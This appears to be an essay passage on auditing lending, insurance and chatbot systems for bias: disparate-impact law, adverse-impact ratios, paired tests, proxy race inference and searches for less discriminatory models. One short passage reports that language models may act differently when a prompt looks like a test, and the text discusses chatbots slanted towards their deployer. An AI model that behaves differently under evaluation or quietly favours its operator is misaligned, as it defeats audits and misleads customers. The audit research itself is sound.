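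These laws protect people from discrimination based on race, sex and similar characteristics. They would not require a brokerage to check whether its chatbot favours the brokerage, which the SEC's withdrawn proposal would have required.

### The incentive not to look

If a sincere belief is enough, a firm does best by avoiding tests that could disprove it. The SEC raised this objection to its own exemption. Suppose that a test costs c and has a probability p of revealing a slant, and that removing the slant would cost the firm g in lost revenue. Where belief is enough, a firm that never tests avoids an average cost of c + p × g.

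Now suppose that the firm is liable for any slant, known or not. Outsiders detect an existing slant with probability q and the firm then loses L. If it doesn't test, it can expect to lose p × q × L. Testing is the cheaper course only if

q × L > g + c/p

If the first check of a complex system costs $156,100, as the SEC estimates, and there is a one in ten chance of a slant worth $1 million to the firm, the right-hand side is about $2.6 million. If outsiders would detect one slant in five, the penalty has to exceed $12.8 million before a firm that cares only about money will test. So liability for effects may also fail to make firms test, particularly where customers can't easily notice a slant. A direct duty to test avoids this problem because an inspector can see from a firm's files whether it tested, without finding a slant first.

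Real firms also care about their customers and reputation, and lenders have a commercial reason to find mistakes. One industry group told the CFPB that its members have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy and to identify policies that needlessly prevent such loans. That claim is plausible for lenders, but a similar claim would be much less plausible for a brokerage whose chatbot oversells the brokerage's own funds.

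Some early evidence suggests that lenders respond to the legal incentive. BLDS and SolasAI, two of the plaintiffs in the Washington suit, are companies that test lenders' models, and they say they have lost work as clients adapted to the new rule. They have an interest in saying so, and the complaint gives no figures. An anonymous commenter predicted instead that banks would keep their testing programs largely unchanged because state law and private lawsuits still expose them to disparate-impact claims.

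The new rule may discourage testing in another way. Several commenters who supported it asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The agency declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Elsewhere in the same document, it described such analyses as part of what makes disparate-impact liability constitutionally suspect. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce reflect a fear that the CFPB would treat voluntary testing and correction as disparate treatment. If so, a cautious lender now has reason not to test, because the results might be used as evidence of intent and acting on them might itself be unlawful.

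### The case against a duty to test

Testing costs money, and customers end up paying much of the cost. The Office of Legal Counsel writes that businesses spend millions of dollars a year checking whether neutral conduct affects groups differently. It cites a declaration that one regulator's reading of a single statute can add over $1 million a year to a company's compliance costs. The declaration supported the Chamber of Commerce's side in a lawsuit against the CFPB, so the figure is probably at the high end. But even a tenth of that would be a heavy fixed cost for a small adviser.

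Tests also raise false alarms. If a firm compares twenty groups and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error each time, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when the comparisons are independent and no group is worse off. The FTC objects more broadly that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification that was important in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who has not had to pay. Larger samples would not help, because these differences are real. This is why the effects test had further steps covering business need and alternatives, though the FTC thinks the business-necessity defence often gives little protection in practice.

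Measuring bias also introduces errors. The FTC calls the usual method of inferring race from surnames and addresses "dodgy". Random mistakes tend to make a gap between racial groups look smaller. But if the method mostly labels people as Black when they live in poor neighbourhoods, the measured gap will include the effect of living in a poor neighbourhood. A brokerage that checks its chatbot for a slant towards its own funds avoids this problem because it doesn't need to infer anyone's race.

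Disparate-impact liability may also discourage useful systems. The CFPB argues that it burdens developers and users of AI and could impair models that would widen access to credit, but cites no model that a lender abandoned for this reason. The National Fair Housing Alliance counters that the Innovation Council, a group of financial technology companies that includes Upstart, called disparate impact part of a "pro-innovation framework". The CFPB's worry still has some basis, because a lender that discarded the random forest in Fuster and colleagues' simulation to avoid a claim about the model's wider gap in interest rates would have refused people it could have served.

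Opponents of disparate-impact rules object most strongly that firms will respond to a disparity by adjusting results by race. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". In the case before him, New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and it defended this as a way to avoid a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled against the city. The FTC concludes that balancing outcomes by group is the only reliable protection against disparate-impact claims.

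The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the CFPB found no example of racial balancing in fifty years of lending under the effects test. Firefighters compete for a fixed number of promotions, but a bank can approve one creditworthy applicant without refusing another. The complaint mentions changes to how lenders treat non-taxable income and criminal records, which apply to every applicant. This is a good answer for many policies, but it goes too far if it means that lenders never use race to correct a model. Upstart's adjustment of graduates' incomes is defensible, but it depended on the race of a college's students, and a lender might hesitate to make it under the new rule.

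Much of this objection applies to what a firm does after a test, and to liability for whatever the test reveals. A legislature could require firms to test and keep the results without making every disparity unlawful. Some pressure would remain, because a firm with an embarrassing number on file will want to improve it. The objection hardly applies to a slant towards the deployer, because a brokerage can stop its chatbot from overselling its own fund without treating any customer differently by race or sex.

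The replies about cost and false alarms apply to brokerages too, and they are good reasons to match the amount of testing to the stakes. But they don't support step 4, which would excuse a firm from testing even when the test is cheap and the possible harm is large. A small adviser can't inspect the training data of a chatbot it licenses, but it can ask the chatbot the same question about its own fund and a rival's a few hundred times, which costs far less than $156,100.

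## Tests that compare outputs

An adviser who asks a chatbot a few hundred questions about two funds still has to decide what to compare, and that choice can determine the result. For example, an invented lender approves 65 per cent of applicants from the north of a city and 40 per cent from the south, and never sees anyone's race. Eighty per cent of its white applicants live in the north, compared with 20 per cent of its Black applicants. All applicants are equally likely to repay, so the lender has no good reason to prefer the north. This lender fails some respectable tests and passes others.

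The tests below need only the system's answers and some facts about the cases, so a deployer can run them on a licensed model without seeing its code or training data.

### Comparing approval rates

The simplest test compares how often each group gets the good result. The lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40) and 45 per cent of Black applicants (0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 40). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the adverse-impact ratio, 45/60 = 0.75.

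A ratio below 0.8 is customarily treated as a warning. This threshold comes from the federal hiring guidelines of the EEOC (1978), the employment discrimination agency. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. For example, if two groups of 20 applicants each have a true approval rate of 50 per cent, the first group's observed rate will fall below four fifths of the second's about 23 per cent of the time by chance.

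The ratio also depends on whether the test counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 99 per cent of one group and 95 per cent of another has an approval ratio of 0.96 and passes, although it refuses the second group five times as often. The threshold is a convention, and the monitor at Upstart used 0.9.

A raw comparison detects a gap whatever its cause, even a combination of variables that nobody thought to examine. But it doesn't show whether the gap is justified. The ratio would still be 0.75 if people in the south did default more often. The comparison can also miss unfair treatment, because a lender that approves 60 per cent of both groups gets a ratio of 1 even if one group is much less likely to default. And it requires knowing everyone's group.

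The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. The National Law Review wrote in July that the government expected to complete the withdrawal in November, with effect from January 2027. The calculations don't depend on the guidelines, because adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method and not a legal theory, as the National Law Review points out. But withdrawal would remove a useful provision. If an employer kept no records of its selection rates and had unusually few workers from some group, the guidelines let agencies infer an adverse impact from the missing records, which gives employers less reason to avoid measuring.

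### Comparing like with like

The lender will reply that applicants differ, and that a fair test compares only those who are alike. Analysts usually do this with a regression, which estimates the gap that remains between groups after adjusting for income, debts and other factors. If the regression leaves out a relevant factor, omitted-variable bias arises again, and this time it can make the analyst see discrimination where there is none. For example, if one group has worse payment histories and the analyst has no record of them, the lender's reasonable caution will look like prejudice.

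Controlling for every available variable can hide a gap in approval rates. If an analyst controls for district, the invented lender appears unbiased, because it approves 65 per cent of both Black and white applicants in the north and 40 per cent of both in the south. The gap disappears because the analyst has compared people only with others whom the lender had already sorted in the same way.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this error included-variable bias. It quotes the legal scholar Ian Ayres on *Griggs*, where a regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap in hiring, even though the court had to judge the employer's diploma requirement itself. Redlining would pass the test in the same way if the analyst controlled for neighbourhood.

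A program without random steps always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a comparison that controls for every input finds no gap, however biased the program is. Adding controls moves the test closer to this guaranteed pass.

Jung and colleagues suggest controlling only for the risk that the decision is supposed to depend on. They first estimate how likely each person is to repay, using all the recorded facts, including race. They include race because leaving out a group trait can distort the estimate. Women, for instance, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without sex overstates their risk. They then compare how the lender treats people from different groups with the same estimated risk. District now counts only as far as it helps to predict repayment. In the invented city it doesn't help at all, so the whole 15-point gap reappears. Finally,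 they work out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the result.

When applied to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, the method showed that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. The disparity was substantially larger than an ordinary regression with all the controls had found.

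The method needs a recorded outcome, and any flaw in that outcome carries over into the test. An auditor who had adjusted the hospital program's scores for predicted cost would have found almost no bias, because the bias came from using cost. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so the risk estimates for those people are partly guesswork.

The economist Gary Becker proposed an older alternative, which uses only data on people who got loans. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender seems to have held Black applicants to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99 or 50. A lender that approves everyone above 90 per cent, regardless of race, will see repayment rates of 95 per cent for white borrowers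 and 99 per cent for Black borrowers. The test would then wrongly indicate a double standard, because it compares average repayment rates, while the lender's standard is the lowest chance of repaying it will accept.

### Changing one detail

A paired test avoids much of this because its two cases are identical except for one detail that should not matter. The tester submits both and compares the answers. Cook and Kazinnik varied an applicant's college, and Betley and colleagues varied the company named in an investment question. Betley and colleagues also asked a related forecasting question with no company named, which helps to distinguish a model that favors its maker from one that is biased against other companies.

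These tests don't require anyone to decide what counts as merit. Whatever interest rate is right for an applicant, the same rate is right for an otherwise identical applicant who went to a different college. The tester has to be able to submit invented cases, but doesn't need labels for real customers or records of who repaid. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail caused the difference.

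A paired test can only detect a reaction to the detail that changed. Suppose a tester sends the invented lender two applications from the south that differ only in the applicant's race. The lender will always treat them the same, because it never receives the applicant's race. Its bias comes from how it uses the address, which the tester kept the same to isolate the effect of race. A paired test on a deleted variable therefore can't reveal bias, though the result could look impressive in a compliance file.

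The tester can change the address as well. That would reveal this lender's bias, but it again raises the question of which differences should not matter, because in another city the address might actually help predict the risk. If the tester changes everything that tends to differ between the groups, the test becomes the raw comparison again. A gap in a paired test is therefore strong evidence of bias, but finding no gap rules out only one kind.

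### One population for every lender

Gillis and Spiess, who used simulated borrowers to show that deleting race from the data may achieve little, propose that regulators test pricing rules before lenders use them. Their proposal is based on the bank stress test, in which American regulators have, since 2009, described a hypothetical recession and had banks estimate how they would fare. In a discrimination stress test, the regulator would keep a set of hypothetical borrowers, run each lender's pricing rule on it, and compare the prices that different groups would get.

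This test only works with automated lending, because a loan officer can't price two thousand imaginary applicants consistently. Unlike waiting for complaints, it checks prices before anyone has paid them. It also gives every lender the same applicants, so a difference between two lenders comes from their rules rather than their customers. The lender doesn't need to know anyone's race, because the regulator's file records it.

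The test's result depends on which borrowers are in the file. Gillis and Spiess applied the same rule to borrowers in the more urban part of the Boston area and to those in the more rural part. The groups' predicted risks looked very similar in one population and quite different in the other. The invented lender is an extreme case. In a city where each group lives half in the north and half in the south, it would approve 52.5 per cent of both and get a ratio of 1. A file therefore has to reproduce the correlations of the place where the rule will operate, or the test can miss the disparity that proxies in the rule would cause there. Gillis and Spiess also want the exact file kept secret, so that lenders can't tune their programs to it. They leave open how much disparity to tolerate and which borrowers count as similar, and regard the second question as mainly one for lawmakers.

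The file must also contain every input the lender's program uses. This is feasible for income and credit scores but difficult for shopping records or phone data, which are likely to contain the proxies nobody has thought of.

For chatbots, the equivalent is to put a fixed set of questions to every deployer's system. This is harder with language models because they may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers from Claude models that raised the possibility of a test, including one that suggested the user might be checking whether the model would accept fabricated documents as real.

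### When nobody recorded race

The usual method of inferring race from surnames and addresses combines two sources: how many people with a given surname belong to each group, and what share of each group lives in a given area. For surname s, area g and group r,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose half the people with a given surname are Black and half are white, and that an area is home to four in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. A resident with that surname is then Black with probability 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8. A newer version of this method also uses first names. Both versions depend on the assumption that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That assumption fails wherever relatives settle near each other. Federal regulators used the original version, based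 only on surname and area, in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) measures how errors in inferred race change the racial gaps an audit finds. The researchers took about 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina postcodes who had stated their race when they registered, and assigned each the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of that age, sex and postcode. They then inferred each voter's race from name and postcode, assigned the voter to the most likely group, and compared the racial gaps in premiums using stated and inferred race.

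Of the voters whom the method labelled Black, 73.9 per cent called themselves Black, and of those it labelled white, 86.1 per cent called themselves white. But of all the voters who called themselves Black, it labelled only 65 per cent correctly, and it labelled 140,072 of them white.

Mislabelling people's race in this way shrinks the measured gap. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. If each person's premium were the average for their true group, people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than true white voters, because over a fifth of them are white. People labelled white would pay $0.37 more, because some of them are not white. The measured gap would then be $1.71, about a third too small.

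The gap that Xin and colleagues actually got with inferred race was too large.

| Black–white gap in monthly premium | Stated race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Controlling for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also for local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The method's errors depend on where people live. It tends to label people Black in mostly Black postcodes and white in mostly white ones, so its labels track postcode more closely than race itself does. Because insurers also set prices by postcode, part of the price difference between places is mistaken for a difference between races. Controlling for local income and poverty didn't fix this, and the estimated gap was still 31 per cent too large.

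The data exaggerate the problem somewhat. Every driver has the same car, record and credit, so premiums can differ only by age, sex and postcode, and the method also relies on postcode. Where price depends less on address, the shrinkage might be the larger effect. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which inferred race overstated disparities and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction, or even assume the direction of the error. One solution is for a trusted third party to hold people's stated race and run the comparison without showing the firm anyone's race.

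### Replacing the group with the firm's gain

A brokerage can adapt these tests by replacing group membership with what it would earn if the customer followed each answer. It can then check whether the chatbot tends to give answers that earn the firm more when other answers would serve the customer equally well.

The same problems arise when testing a chatbot's recommendations. A raw comparison might show that the chatbot recommends the house fund more often than a rival's, but that isn't a slant if the house fund is cheaper. A conditional comparison can hide a slant, as it did with the lender. Take the model that ranked the house fund first because brokers had pitched it more often. If an auditor controls for each fund's past sales, because it seems reasonable to recommend popular funds more often, the model will appear to treat the two funds alike. The auditor should instead control for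 what the customer gets, such as cost, risk and suitability.

A paired test is easy to run here. The tester describes two funds, swaps their names and sees whether the recommendation follows the name or the description. She can also keep the funds the same and tell the chatbot in half the runs that it works for the brokerage and in the other half that it works for the rival. Lehr and colleagues reversed a model's preference between AI companies by changing the identity they gave it. The tester can check whether the same thing happens at a brokerage without knowing why it happens.

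Swapping names is useless when the question contains none. A customer who asks whether to trade this week or leave her savings alone has not mentioned any firm, yet one answer pays the brokerage and the other doesn't. For such questions the tester needs some idea of how often a disinterested adviser would recommend trading, and the obvious candidate is another model:

excess gain = average of (firm's gain from its system's answer − firm's gain from the reference model's answer to the same question)

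If the brokerage earns $5 per trade, and its chatbot recommends trading in 55 per cent of cases while the reference model does so in 50 per cent, the extra trades would earn the brokerage an average of 25 cents per question. This difference alone doesn't show a slant, since the chatbot may be right. The tester can then ask independent experts to review only the questions on which the two models disagree, without telling them which model gave which answer.

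### Finding a model with no stake

It is hard to know whether the reference model is neutral. Catal and colleagues chose controls from companies with no known tie to the services being tested. This removes the obvious motive for bias but no other source of it, so a control's outputs could still favor some services over others.

When two models judge each other's code, a researcher can score each against a neutral third model. *Style, Not Self* does this for Gemini and DeepSeek, with Claude Haiku as the neutral judge. But Claude likes code with explanatory comments more than either of them does, and Gemini writes such comments. Measured against Claude, DeepSeek therefore seemed to prefer its own code and Gemini seemed to dislike its own. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini picks Gemini's code 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek picks it 55 per cent and the neutral judge picks it 70 per cent.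 Gemini then appears to undervalue its own code by 10 points, and DeepSeek to favour its own by 15. Adding the two gives a combined favouritism of 5 points, which is the difference between Gemini's 60 and DeepSeek's 55 and would be the same with any neutral judge. So researchers can measure the two models' combined favouritism, but how it divides between them depends on which neutral judge is used.

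Comparing models' outputs still doesn't reveal a bias that all the models share, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows how large such a bias can be. It reanalyses an experiment in which five language models and human readers chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five models chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. No model showed an extra preference for its own maker's writing, though the data would very probably have revealed a preference of five percentage points. A tester who used one of these models as the reference for another would therefore have concluded that nothing was wrong. The author has a disclosed commercial interest, selling measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the counts are public.

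The remedy is an outside standard, like the CDC's count of doses that exposed the error in the vaccination surveys. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers, uses both kinds of baseline. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges to isolate favouritism towards related models. A customer should also care about the figure before the subtraction, because slanted advice harms her just as much when every model shares the slant. Human raters have weaknesses too, as the flattering update to ChatGPT showed, but theirs are different from the models'.

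A brokerage could also use its own chatbot, with the firm's instructions removed, as the reference. This comparison shows what the instructions added, but it doesn't detect any slant in the underlying model, because both versions share it.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot told her to trade. An honest chatbot recommends trading in 50 per cent of such cases and a slanted one in 55 per cent, so her answer is only 1.1 times as likely from the slanted one. Someone who thought the chatbot was equally likely to be honest or slanted should now put the chance of a slant at 52 per cent. No single answer can give much stronger evidence, because a slant is a difference in how often the chatbot recommends trading, and the advice may have been right for her. Finke and Casper likewise say that nobody could detect their own results in normal use.

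The number of answers needed follows from a standard formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two true rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, a tester needs, for each condition,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 50 and 55 per cent, the test needs 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560, answers from each system. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

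| True rates | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

An adviser who asks 300 questions of each kind would probably notice a gap of ten percentage points or more, but she has only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of five. A clean result from a test of that size is therefore weak evidence against a small slant, which can still be worth a good deal to a firm with a million customers.

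The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and 1,560 runs of the same question are not 1,560 independent pieces of evidence about how a chatbot treats customers. They measure very precisely how it responds to one sentence. Suppose the gap between the two conditions averages five points over all the ways a customer might put the question, but varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of τ, also five points. With k wordings and n answers per condition in total, the error of the estimated gap is roughly

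√(τ²/k + 0.4975/n)

With 1,560 answers spread over three wordings, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 percentage points, too large to detect a gap of five points reliably. Running the same three wordings a million times lowers it only to 2.9 points. Spreading the original 1,560 answers over twenty wordings, with 78 answers each, lowers it to 2.1 points. For this reason, the critic of Betley and colleagues' experiment objected to collecting a thousand answers for each of three wordings.

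Catal and colleagues accounted better for repeated attempts at the same prompt. Each model wrote 1,200 pieces of code, five for each of 240 prompts. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew prompts at random, with replacement, 10,000 times, keeping the five attempts at each prompt together, and recalculated the result each time. If a model chose Google in all five attempts at a prompt, that therefore counted as evidence from one prompt, rather than as five independent results. A brokerage can easily get varied wordings because its customers have already written them.

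## Tests that examine inputs, alternative models and internal workings

A brokerage can compare a chatbot's answers to find out whether it recommends trading too often, but not why it does. If the brokerage also has the training data, or can retrain the system, it can look for the cause and check whether a better version was available. A firm that licenses its model from another company can do little of this. The tests below are therefore mainly suited to companies that build models, including lenders and insurers that build their own.

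### Watching a weight move

An insurer that suspects a variable is a proxy for race can fit the same regression with and without race. By the omitted-variable formula, adding race changes the variable's weight by γδ, the part that came from race.

Colorado's insurance regulator put this test into a draft rule for life insurers in 2023. Huang and Hooker (2026) describe the steps in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from name and address. It then regresses either approval or the premium per $1,000 of cover on the traditional underwriting factors, the newer variables and race, and repeats the regression without race. Under the draft, if the weight of any newer variable changes between the two regressions, that is evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. The FTC used similar reasoning in 2007 to examine whether credit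 scores in car insurance were proxies for race or neighbourhood income.

Two regressions almost never give exactly the same weight, so the insurer has to know how large a change could arise by chance. Huang and Hooker found that the usual calculation gets this wrong, because it treats the two weights as if they came from separate samples. Both come from the same data, so their errors rise and fall together and mostly cancel when one weight is subtracted from the other:

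variance of the change = variance of weight 1 + variance of weight 2 − 2 × covariance

Huang and Hooker applied the test to premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for one standard driver in 923 postcodes. The suspected variable was the state's figure for average claims costs in each postcode, and the attribute they added was whether at least half the residents were non-white. Including the covariance between the two weights' errors made the standard error 92 per cent smaller on average, which implies a correlation of about 0.99 between those errors. All 34 changes in weight were statistically significant when the covariance was included, and none was when it was left out. They also required the weight to change by more than 10 per cent, a threshold they chose themselves, and 16 insurers exceeded it.

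The statistical correction is right, but in this case the changes reveal little about proxies. Each change is γδ, where γ is the price gap between minority and white postcodes that remains after controlling for claims costs, and δ depends only on the postcodes, which are nearly the same for every insurer. So the test multiplies each insurer's price gap by nearly the same number. In the published figures, the change is about 9 per cent of the gap, whether the gap is small or large. A direct comparison of prices is more useful. All 34 insurers charged more in minority postcodes than in white postcodes with similar claims costs, by between $34 and $158 a year.

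USAA Casualty exceeds the 10 per cent threshold with a gap of $35, while Metropolitan Group stays below it with a gap of $120. This is because Metropolitan's premiums also depend heavily on claims costs, so the change is a smaller share of a large weight.

The choice of outcome variable also matters. Suppose an insurer's pricing formula is a weighted sum, and an auditor regresses prices on every variable in it. The regression will reproduce the prices exactly, and adding race will change nothing, even if every variable is a proxy for race. To find out whether a program learned proxies, the auditor has to regress what the program was trained to predict, such as claims, as the FTC did. A brokerage could regress past sales on the features of each fund, then add its own revenue from the fund. But if a fund's fee class exactly determines that revenue, no regression can separate their effects.

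Huang and Hooker also propose an equivalence test, which may be more valuable than the corrected formula. A firm passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. If the interval is too wide to decide, the verdict is "insufficient information". In a conventional test, a firm passes unless the data prove a gap, so a firm with little data usually passes. All 34 insurers failed the equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 per cent of the average premium, or $18.51. Half of them would have passed if the only limit had been a price ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, so somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. These results illustrate the method but don't establish that any insurer discriminates. They compare postcodes instead of people, and the insurance industry disputes that the state's figures measure each insurer's risk.

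### How much a variable gives away

Another kind of test leaves prices out and measures how well a variable's values identify members of a group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, calls this proxy capacity. The tester sorts people by the variable, divides them into, say, ten equal parts, and calculates what share of each part belongs to the group. The variable's proxy capacity is the highest of these shares.

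Sharma uses the highest share because an average can hide a value that reveals group membership. In one simulation, 1 per cent of people had a trait, and about 85 per cent of them belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The correlation between the trait and the group was only 0.18, but a flexible model can still treat people with the trait differently.

A fixed cut-off would be unfair to small groups. For 95 per cent of the people with some value to belong to a group that makes up half the population, the value must be 19 times as common among members as among others. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, it must be 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this multiple, B, and calculates the threshold from it. If π is the group's share of the population,

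threshold = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19 and π = 0.2, the threshold is 83 per cent.

The firm chooses B, and that choice can decide whether a variable counts as a proxy. In Californian census data, Sharma found that about 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12 per cent of people overall. With B = 3, the threshold is 28 per cent, and education narrowly counts as a proxy. With B = 19, the value in the simulations, the threshold would be 72 per cent and education would pass easily. Sharma suggests that firms look at variables that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, when they set B. That is practical, but it makes the test depend on existing practice. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

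Sharma proposes adjusting a variable that fails such a test, rather than deleting it as firms usually do. A second program calculates a correction for each person from the other variables, and is trained to lower the highest share. In the Californian data, one version lowered the share from 29 to about 16 per cent and kept about three quarters of what education added to predictions of income.

The adjustment does not reduce the total information about each person's group in the final model's inputs. The model receives both the adjusted variable and the variables that the second program used to calculate the correction, so a sufficiently flexible model could reproduce the correction, subtract it and recover the original value.

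Sharma acknowledges that variables can each pass the test and still jointly reveal the group. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of applicants, and each of forty yes-or-no facts is true of 60 per cent of members and 40 per cent of everyone else. If one of these facts is true of an applicant, the chance that she belongs to the group is 27 per cent, far below the 83 per cent threshold. Now suppose 24 of the forty are true of her, which is typical for a member. If the facts are independent within each group, this pattern is about 26 times (1.5⁸) as common among members as among others, so the chance that she belongs to the group is 86 per cent. Each of the forty facts passes the test, although together they identify about half of the group's members.

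The coefficient-shift test has a similar weakness, because when a model has many weights, each may move too little to distinguish from chance. One remedy is to predict the group from all the variables at once, as the monitor at Upstart did. But an accurate prediction shows only that the model could sort people by group, not that it does. Comparing the model with others that would have served the same purpose can provide evidence of what it does.

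### Models that would have done as well

Training usually involves chance, for example in which records a model learns from and in what order. If a lender trains its model again, the new version will make a similar number of mistakes, but about different people. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, and a model wrongly refuses 50 people from one group and 30 from the other. A second model wrongly refuses 40 from each. Both models make 80 such mistakes, but the gap between the groups' approval rates differs by four percentage points from one model to the other.

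In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models thousands of times on public data about credit, jobs and housing. The gap in approval rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. A lender that trains only one model in effect picks its gap at random from this range.

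A less discriminatory alternative must also serve the lender's purpose, but the law is unclear on how well it must do so. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts in employment cases have required an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested a "comparably effective" one. Upstart and its monitor never settled a similar disagreement.

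Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a fairer model must be less accurate only when the existing model is already very accurate. Lenders sometimes argue that this trade-off always applies. Suppose that 80 per cent of one group of 1,000 people and 70 per cent of another group of the same size would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, which leaves a gap of ten percentage points between the groups' approval rates. Closing the gap takes at least 100 wrong decisions out of 2,000, or 5 per cent. So for any model with an accuracy of 95 per cent or less, some rule is at least as accurate and has no gap. Few lending models come close to 95 per cent on such a task. The proof doesn't show that anyone could find the rule without knowing in advance who will repay.

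Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the best rule can be computationally intractable. But they show that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a rule as close to the best as it likes. A firm that didn't look for a better model therefore has a weak excuse if it says it couldn't find the least discriminatory one.

The simplest search needs three separate sets of data. The lender trains many versions of its model on the first set, changing only the random settings or the sample of records. It discards versions that aren't accurate enough, measures the gap for each remaining version on the second set, and picks the version with the smallest gap. It then measures that version's gap again on the third set, which wasn't used to choose it.

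Laufer and colleagues skipped the accuracy filter and picked the best of 100 versions each time. They used a large dataset on incomes and a much smaller one on German borrowers. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the chosen version's gap on new data and the average version's.

| Model and what varied | Income data | German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, sample of records | −4.53 | −0.19 |
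| Logistic regression, sample of records | −1.70 | −1.36 |
| Random forest, random settings | −0.58 | +0.15 |
| Random forest, sample of records | −0.96 | −0.61 |

All four reductions in the income data were statistically significant. The two random forests also became slightly better at predicting, but the logistic regression became worse. No change in the German data was significant. The version that looked best was also the best on new data in 0.4 to 1.8 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent expected from picking at random.

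Gains vanish in this way because the smallest of 100 measured gaps is small partly because of lucky measurement error. If the versions' true gaps and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e, the best of 100 versions will seem to beat the average by about 2.5 × √(s² + e²), but only a share s²/(s² + e²) of that is real. With s = 1 point and e = 2 points, the search will seem to cut the gap by 5.6 points but will really cut it by 1.1. The German dataset was small, which makes e large, and its gap was tiny to begin with.

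By chance, an honest search will sometimes pass over a model that later proves fairer, so Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for having considered and rejected such a model. Someone suing a lender, however, can design her alternative after seeing the data. At the extreme, her rule could approve exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every applicant since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on measured results alone and must judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new applicants.

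A lender also needs to know when it may stop searching. After t versions, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(t + 1), so after 60 it is 1.6 per cent. If a new best version improves the gap by half a point, the expected gain from training one more is less than a hundredth of a point. Hays and colleagues found much the same in their data, and their method puts an upper limit on the expected gain during the search. The lender can stop when that limit is worth less than the cost of another model, and keep the calculation as evidence that it searched properly. Their roughly four million models cost about $165 in total to train. Commercial models learn from far more than the 3,000 records used here, so each would cost more, and the versions would probably differ less.

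In an American employment case, the plaintiff must prove that a better alternative exists, usually without the employer's model or data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that requires the employer to disclose only a small sample of the data and the approximate size of the model and its training data. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models on the sample, fits a curve for the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that such models can reach, and extrapolates the curve to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model falls well short of the curve, better ones exist. Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data, and I don't expect a court to accept the extrapolation without some test on real hiring records.

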